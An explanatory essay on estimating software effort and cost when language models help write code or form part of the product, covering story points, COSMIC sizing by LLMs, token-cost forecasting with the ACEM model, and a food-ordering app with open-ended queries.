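Suppose two features each took 100 hours before AI. With AI, writing the code takes a fifth as long, checking and correcting it takes twice as long, and nothing else changes.

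| Activity | Feature A before | Feature A with AI | Feature B before | Feature B with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 50 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Checking and correcting | 15 | 30 | 45 | 90 |
| Everything else | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Total hours | 100 | 75 | 100 | 129 |

The old records may show only that each feature took 100 hours. An estimator can't tell from those totals that similar work will now take 75 hours in one case and 129 in the other.

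*Toward LLM-aware software effort estimation* (Alaswad, Poovammal and Aljaddouh, 2026) reports mismatches between the complexity people assigned to tasks and the effort the tasks took when a language model helped. Of the tasks labelled highly complex, 78 per cent took less than a quarter of the expected effort, so a task estimated at 40 hours might take under 10. About 22 per cent of the tasks labelled simple took more than 180 per cent of the expected effort, so a task estimated at 4 hours might take more than 7. These overruns came mainly from checking the code and fitting it into existing systems.

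The paper concludes that models such as COCOMO can't be corrected by changing their constants, because they assume that people build the software. But it describes its figures as illustrative observations from an exploratory analysis, and these are not enough evidence for such a sweeping conclusion.

A later experiment by Alaswad, Poovammal and colleagues, reported in *Hybrid intelligence effort for software effort estimation in LLM assisted development*, had less dramatic results. In it, 22 developers completed 110 real tasks with the help of language models. Story points alone explained about 72 per cent of the variation in effort. Adding measures of how the developers interacted with the model and checked its output raised this to about 80 per cent. Human checking and correction affected effort more than anything else the researchers measured.

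Story points explain 72 per cent of the variation in effort, a strong relation equivalent to a correlation of about 0.85, although Alaswad and colleagues emphasise that the points miss the main sources of effort. The extra measures reduce the unexplained part from 28 to 20 per cent, which makes the typical error only about 15 per cent smaller. In Kemerer's test, calibrated function points explained 55 per cent of the variation for projects that people programmed without AI, but the two studies are too different for a close comparison.

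Those measures are also hard to use in a forecast, because nobody knows before a task starts how many times the model will have to try again or how long a person will spend correcting its output. The time spent on corrections is part of the total effort, so it naturally helps to explain that total.

The result suggests that a team can keep its story points but needs to remeasure how many it completes in a given period. This may change quickly, because developers may need to correct newer models less often than those used in the experiment (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1).

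Function points have a similar problem. Shape of Code's *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026) points out that people can still count them as before, because published standards fix the rules, but the cost of building each one changes. Jones also suspects that developers will put more functionality into each task so that it still fills a round number of hours. A company's records would then still be full of one-hour and seven-hour tasks, but each task would contain more than it used to.

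### How a team can measure its own speed-up

A team can collect its own new records. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, the software consultant Shore (2026) recommends a small version of METR's trial. The team estimates each task, then decides at random whether to use AI for it. Afterwards, it divides the actual time by the estimate and compares the two groups of tasks.

If tasks without AI typically take 1.4 times their estimate and tasks with AI take 0.9 times theirs, AI reduces the time by about 36 per cent. The estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as they are wrong in the same way for both groups. The team therefore has to estimate before it knows which tasks will use AI. Otherwise people who expect AI to help will give lower estimates for those tasks, and the comparison will understate the speed-up.

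Mixing the two kinds of task over the same period also avoids the common mistake of comparing last year with this year and crediting AI with all the improvement. Companies often improve other things when they introduce AI, such as how developers talk to the business side.

METR's second trial shows how this can fail, because developers who dislike working without AI may withhold the tasks where it helps most. Shore suggests letting the comparison group use a little cheap AI instead of none, which might make people more willing to take part. The team would probably also have to repeat the measurement, because gains were still growing after ten months at the company that He and colleagues studied.

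### Forecasting the token bill

A company that uses agents also pays for tokens, the short pieces of text by which language model providers bill. Project estimates now often have to include this cost, although it is not a measure of effort.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured token use for eight models on 500 programming tasks, with four runs of each task. When the same model repeated a task, the longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest. In extreme cases, the difference was up to 30 times.

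Such large differences are possible because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes about 2.6 million tokens over 50 steps and about 10 million over 100. An agent that makes a mistake and needs twice as many steps therefore uses about four times as many tokens. Providers charge much less for text that the model has already processed, but in a detailed analysis of one model, this repeated text was still the largest part of the bill.

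Among runs of the same task, accuracy was usually highest at a moderate cost, and the most expensive runs often involved repeatedly opening and editing the same files.

Human judgements of difficulty predicted token use only weakly. Experts had sorted the tasks by how long a developer would need, and the rank correlation between this order and token use was 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. About 7 per cent of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. Story points that predict a team's development effort quite well may therefore predict its token bill rather badly.

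The agents also forecast their own effort poorly. Bai and colleagues let each one inspect the code and then predict how many tokens it would use on the task. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and every model's predictions tended to be too low. For two older Claude models, making the forecast cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

The cost also depends on choices that have little to do with the size of the work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that the cost of the same merged feature, with the same model, varied about 2.5-fold depending on the software that ran the agent. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7 per cent. An estimator can address both by settling on one tool and writing a fuller specification before asking for a forecast.

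### ACEM, a cost model for agents

El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a formula for the whole cost of a project in which agents do much of the work. ACEM stands for Agentic Cost Estimation Model, and it adds up three costs:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{tokens} + \text{human oversight} + \text{infrastructure}$$

The cost of human oversight is the hours people spend reviewing the agents' work and dealing with rejected work, multiplied by their hourly cost. Infrastructure covers the computers and services the agents need, apart from the language model.

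To estimate the tokens, the model starts with the number a task would need if the agent got it right the first time. It then multiplies this by a revision factor:

$$\text{revision factor} = 1 + r \times n$$

Here $r$ is the share of the agent's results that a reviewer or an automatic check rejects, and $n$ is the average number of extra attempts after each rejection. If 30 per cent of results are rejected and each rejection leads to an average of 1.5 extra attempts, the factor is 1 + 0.30 × 1.5 = 1.45. A hundred tasks that would each need a million tokens would use 145 million instead of 100 million. A second factor raises the figure for later tasks, because the agent's input includes more and more earlier text.

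El-Ramly works through two invented examples, leaving out infrastructure:

| | Simple form field | Complex feature |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $0.38 | $35.48 |
| Human oversight | $6.51 | $117.50 |
| Tokens as share of total | 5.5% | 23.2% |

People's time is the larger cost in both, so an error in forecasting the review hours would matter more than the same percentage error in forecasting tokens. But El-Ramly chose the numbers that produce these amounts and has not fitted any of the model's constants to project data, so the amounts are not evidence about real projects.

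For a company with no data of its own, he suggests taking the rejection rate from an agent's failure rate on a published benchmark. That rate could easily be too low, since a reviewer might reject code that passes the benchmark's tests. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that agents in 2025 often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or important tests.

El-Ramly recommends at least 90 trial tasks to fit the full model, three for each of its 30 constants, which cover different kinds and difficulties of task. A smaller version needs only five to eight constants. With either version, the company may have to fit the constants again when it changes its AI model or agent.

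El-Ramly also recognises that a single figure may be unsuitable when token use varies so much, and suggests that later versions could give a range of costs with probabilities. He plans to test ACEM against real projects with measures that include mean relative error. That measure favours low estimates, so constants that understate the cost of agents could score better in the test.

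## A food-ordering app whose users can ask for anything

When agents write the code, developers still decide what the finished software should do. They lose some of that control when the product itself contains a language model and users can type whatever they like. In such a product, which has a "model-set scope", the model interprets each request and picks the data and functions to use, so no fixed specification covers everything the software must do.

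*Effort and Size Estimation in Software Projects* (Coelho, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a food-ordering app and proposes a way to count the parts of such a system before anyone builds it. Most of the researchers work at Zscaler, a security software company.

### Seven components and one sample question

Suppose a company wants its app to let users quickly order a gourmet margherita pizza that arrives within 20 minutes. In a conventional design, the developers draw the screens and work out what data and algorithms they need. Coelho and colleagues count two tables (restaurants and menus), one algorithm that calculates the delivery time, and four screen elements. The team then uses its experience to estimate the effort for these seven components. If similar components have taken 10 hours each, the feature should take about 70 hours. The count leaves out payment, which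 a real app would need.

Now suppose the company replaces the screens with a text box, and the only specification is the sample request "I want to order a gourmet Margherita pizza in 20 minutes." Users might type any of these instead:

- Can this restaurant deliver in 20 minutes? The app only has to answer yes or no.
- Which restaurants deliver gourmet pizza in 20 minutes? The app needs a way to summarise or display a list.
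- Which are the 20 best-rated restaurants that can do it? The app probably needs another table, for the ratings.

The questions look alike but require different amounts of work. A developer who considers only the yes-or-no version will underestimate the other two. Users can see when a conventional screen has no button for sorting by rating, but a text box doesn't show them what the app can't do, and people expect a language model to cope with variations. Coelho and colleagues write that estimating from a single question may become "an almost impossible task".

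### Listing the parts with a planner

Their solution is to generate more questions and list what the app would need to answer them all:

1. The team writes down some questions the system must be able to answer.
2. For each one, a language model generates several related questions that a user might ask.
3. A planner, the part of an agent that breaks a request into smaller tasks, lists the data sources, algorithms and interfaces needed to answer them. It also receives the parts already on the list and an instruction to avoid redundant ones.
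4. People check the new entries for duplicates, unnecessary parts and things the model has made up.
5. After the last question, people check the whole list again.

For the pizza request, the model generated six related questions. The planner then listed 22 algorithms, 11 data sources and 10 interfaces. The text box is an eleventh interface, which brings the total to 44 components, more than six times the original seven. At 10 hours each, the estimate rises from 70 hours to 440.

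Much of this increase comes from added features and has little to do with the language model. The 44 components cover payment, order tracking, promotions and a choice of crusts, none of which were in the conventional count. An app with ordinary screens would also need far more than seven components to offer these features.

### More questions, more components

The table groups the planner's list by the question each entry appears to serve.

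| Question | Algorithms | Data sources | Interfaces | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Nearby pizzerias | 3 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Promotions | 4 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| Crust and cheese options | 2 | 2 | 1 | 29 |
| Best-rated restaurant | 3 | 2 | 1 | 35 |
| Minimum order and fees | 3 | 2 | 1 | 41 |
| Filtering the search | 1 | 0 | 1 | 43 |

If the model had generated three related questions instead of six, the total would have been 30 components, including the text box. Coelho and colleagues expect the list to stabilise as the team adds questions, but the example shows little sign of this. The first five related questions each added five to eight components, and only the last and vaguest added fewer. Users might also ask about allergies, refunds or repeating last week's order.

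The prompt pushed the component count up by requiring exactly six questions, each needing different data sources, algorithms and interfaces. When questions have to differ in this way, each new one adds components.

The total also depends on who removes redundant components from the list, and the count of 44 was made before any were removed. Two algorithms check whether the pizza is available, and two estimate the delivery time. Two others only combine functions that the planner had already defined, and one general filter could replace three separate restaurant filters. Three pairs of data sources overlap, as do two of the interfaces. Removing or merging these leaves 34 components and cuts the estimate by 23 per cent, to 340 hours, though a stricter reviewer could merge more.

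### Whether the count restores the old precision

Coelho and colleagues conclude that their procedure regains the precision that user stories and use cases once offered, but they don't test this. Nobody built the app or recorded any hours, so there is no actual effort to compare with an estimate. They also show only one list for one example, so readers can't tell whether a second run would produce a similar list.

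Even a complete list of components would not be enough to estimate the hours of work. The text box counts as one component, just as a promotion screen does. But the developers have to make the model choose correctly among 22 algorithms, ask for details when a request is unclear, and refuse what the app can't do. If that takes 200 hours instead of 10, the estimate for the 44 components rises from 440 hours to 630. The relation between size and effort was already unstable for ordinary software, and a team new to this kind of product has no records of how long its most unfamiliar part takes to build.

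The procedure is more convincing as a way to document what the app will and won't do. If the list has no data source for allergens, the team and the client can see before work starts that the app won't answer questions about allergies.

### Language models as component counters

Testing whether a model can list components accurately is easier when there is an agreed right answer. Several researchers have run such tests with COSMIC, an international standard that measures software size by counting movements of data. Each time data enters from a user or another system, goes out to one, or moves to or from storage, it counts as one point. Adding a new customer to a hotel system takes three points, because the user enters the details, the system stores them, and the system shows a confirmation or an error message.

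In *Could an LLM Like chatGPT Perform a Functional Size Measurement*, Valdés-Souto and Torres-Robledo (2024) had ChatGPT-4o measure three functions of a course registration system twice each.

| Function | Correct size | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a teacher's details | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| View the course offerings | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Change a student's schedule | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 23 | 26 |

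All six counts were wrong, and the mean relative error was 55 per cent (misprinted as 5.53 per cent in the paper's text). The two runs also gave different results for every function.

Simple mistakes made ChatGPT's first count for adding a teacher three points too high. It counted the user's command and the blank form, although neither moves any data that COSMIC counts. It also counted two error messages, when the rules allow one point for all the messages in a function. In the second run it repeated these mistakes and added three more movements, two of them to the course catalogue and billing systems. The prompt may have caused those two, since it stated that there must be movements to and from both systems.

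Models do much better with worked examples and smaller steps. In *LLM-Based Automation of COSMIC Functional Size Measurement from Use Cases*, De Vito, Di Martino and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted seven points instead of three when simply asked to measure the hotel function. They then built a tool called CosMet, which has GPT-4 split the text into single actions and then identify the data movements. The prompts contain 16 example sentences for the first step and seven measured functions for the second.

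They tested CosMet ten times on 123 use cases from seven systems. On average it got 587 of the 593 data movements right. Two certified experts who had separately measured the same use cases disagreed on 20 movements before they settled on the reference answers, so six errors are few by human standards. Some of the errors involved data that the text didn't mention. In a medical system, for example, CosMet missed the settings that the software sends to a machine-learning component when asking it to classify a patient.

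In *A Hybrid Framework for COSMIC Measurement*, Laqrichi had GPT-4 identify the data and their sources and destinations, then used fixed rules for the counting. The method measured three systems at 102, 114 and 10 points, compared with correct sizes of 102, 119 and 12. The exact match was for the course registration system that ChatGPT had failed to measure correctly. But the official measurement of that system is public, so GPT-4 may have seen the answer in training.

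Both tools need someone to decide beforehand what the software will do. CosMet starts from finished use cases, and Laqrichi assumes the requirements document covers exactly the functions in scope. Today's models would probably make fewer counting mistakes than GPT-4, but the pizza app would still be hard to estimate because of the questions nobody has written down.

A tool's accuracy also depends on how an organisation writes its requirements. *Automating Software Size Measurement With Language Models* (Tenekeci, Kennouche and Demirörs, 2026) found that models trained on an organisation's own requirements measured size clearly better than models trained on a general mixture. Counting tools therefore seem to need local data, like the formulas that turn size into effort.

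The COSMIC rules do not yet fully cover AI products. In 2026, Becha, Sellami and Bouassida used the method to measure 41 chatbots. They found it effective for the ordinary application around a chatbot but concluded that it needs an extension for the AI part. Size did not correlate with users' ratings, downloads or visits, though popularity is a poor test of a measure meant for estimating effort. In *Industry Context*, COSMIC, the group that maintains the standard, acknowledges gaps in its guidelines for AI software. In November 2026, it published a case study on sizing the requirements of such software.

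### What each method takes for granted

Expert judgement relies on memory of similar work. A developer who has built a restaurant search can estimate another one. But given only a sample question, developers have to imagine what else users will ask, and two developers will imagine different things. Among the bidders for Simula's system, the highest estimate was more than eight times the lowest, even though the bidders considered the specification clear. The range would probably be even wider if the specification were a single sentence.

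Comparable-project estimation needs features that are known in advance and reflect the amount of work. The number of screens often works for ordinary business software, but an assistant may have just one, so a program that compares projects by their screens could match it with the smallest app in the company's records. The number of supported question types would probably be a better feature, but records of ordinary projects don't contain it.

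Reference class forecasting assumes that the new project has the same kind of risk as the finished ones. The UK government's figures for IT projects worldwide end in 2017, before products like this existed. The assistant has all the usual risks of a software project plus an uncertain scope, so the overruns in those figures are at best a minimum estimate of its own.

Counting models need a fixed list of components. In the pizza app, the count grows with the number of questions. COCOMO has the same problem, because someone has to guess the lines of code for functions that nobody has defined. Calibration doesn't solve this, because it adjusts the hours per component, while the main error here is in the number of components.

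All of these methods also depend on knowing when the work is finished. A conventional search function is finished when it returns the right restaurants, but an assistant will understand some wordings of a request and misunderstand others, and the team can always improve it further. If nobody has defined what is good enough, the team can stop when the planned hours run out, and the estimate will look perfectly accurate. A team that measures its velocity in story points has a similar problem, because it has to decide which tasks to count as completed.

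### Fixing the scope with a list and a test set

Most of these objections weaken if the team decides which questions the app will support. It could list seven types of question and have the app refuse all others. It could then write 200 requests with the correct response to each, and agree with the client that the app is finished when it handles 95 per cent of them correctly. The list of parts is then fixed again, and the team can estimate most of them as it would in any other project.

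The finish line is still somewhat blurred. If the app handles 190 of the 200 requests correctly, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 92 to 98 per cent, so it might fail on a different set of 200. Passing separate tests for each function isn't enough either. If a request needs five functions and the model uses each one correctly 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole request succeeds only about 90 per cent of the time:

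$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

The client also loses part of the text box's appeal, because users can no longer ask for anything they like. And the team can't tell from a test set how many hours it will take to pass it. If the first version handles 80 per cent of the requests correctly, the rest might need only a small change to the prompt, or they might need a new design.

The setup of CosMet gives a small example of how much of the work can be evaluation. De Vito and colleagues estimate that adapting the tool to a new organisation takes 18 to 30 hours:

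| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Studying how the organisation writes its use cases | 2–4 |
| Choosing representative use cases | 4–8 |
| Adapting the examples, with repeated testing | 8–12 |
| Validating the results and making adjustments | 4–6 |

The last two rows make up 60 to 67 per cent of the total. None of the four adds a data source, algorithm or interface, so an estimate based on a component count would include no time for them. The hours come from the first author's professional experience, not from time sheets. Counting data movements is also a much narrower task than helping people order food. The table leaves out the work two experts did to produce reference answers by measuring all 593 movements in the main test.

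A team that builds on an outside provider's model may have to repeat its tests after delivery, and perhaps rewrite its prompts, even if its own code hasn't changed. Valdés-Souto and Torres-Robledo noticed that ChatGPT's results kept changing while they were writing their paper, because its provider can alter the model at any time.

### Requirements written by a model

A model can also influence the scope before development starts, by writing the requirements. This causes less trouble for estimation, because people can review the requirements and approve them as a fixed specification. The usual methods then apply, but any mistakes left in the requirements will affect the estimate.

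Some lists of requirements are too long. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) describes LENS, a tool that extracts requirements from interviews with a client's staff. LENS found every explicitly stated requirement, but only 73 per cent of the requirements it listed were real. At that rate, a list with 100 real requirements would have about 137 entries, and an estimate based on the unchecked list would be about 37 per cent too high if each entry took the same effort.

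Two thirds of the false requirements came from mentions of manual work that nobody had asked to automate. In another case, someone at the client asked for confirmation that a process was now automated, and the tool wrote a requirement to automate it. The published percentages are consistent with a total of only six false requirements, so the 73 per cent may be quite uncertain. The tool also did best at a setting that makes a model's answers more random, so a second run could produce a different list.

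Other lists are incomplete. In *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025), researchers at an IT consulting company had several models write specifications from the documents of an earlier project. All the models missed certain user stories because the documents didn't contain enough information about them. An estimate based on any of these lists would omit those functions, and comparing the lists wouldn't reveal the gap. The drafts also often needed human rework, although only one analyst judged them, and she had written the original specification.

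The choice of model also affects the size. *LLM assisted web application functional requirements generation* (2025) compared four models given the same description of a canteen management system. It found that GPT produced the fewest of the use cases in the reference specification, but the ones it did produce were the most complete. A company that only counts use cases could therefore get a smaller estimate just by using GPT. Use case points would correct some of this because they also depend on the number of transactions.

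Language models can also add work that a component count hardly covers. *Automated Non-Functional Requirements Generation in Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models given 34 functions wrote 1,593 requirements for qualities such as security and speed, or about 47 per function. Reading each requirement for two minutes would take 53 hours. Function points allow for such qualities only through the 14 system ratings, which can raise the total by at most 35 per cent.

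### Agents that choose what to build

An agent has even more influence on the scope if a company gives it a goal instead of a list of functions. Suppose the company behind the pizza app asks an agent to increase repeat orders. The agent might add a button that repeats the last order, which takes little work, or a loyalty scheme with new tables, screens and payment rules. Or it might try the button, find that few customers use it, and then build the loyalty scheme. Nobody can list the components at the start because the agent hasn't chosen them yet.

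The company can still limit the cost. It could allow 40 hours of developers' time for reviewing the agent's work, cap the number of tokens, and see how far the agent gets. The 40 hours are a spending limit and don't depend on anyone's forecast. The company will know the most it can spend, but not what it will get for the money.

If the company needs a forecast, it can make the agent propose each change before building it. Once the agent has proposed the loyalty scheme, the developers can list its parts and estimate the hours they will need to check them. That estimate covers only the proposed change, and the company has to decide again when the agent suggests the next one. This approach also gives the agent less freedom, and the time people spend reading its proposals is part of the effort.
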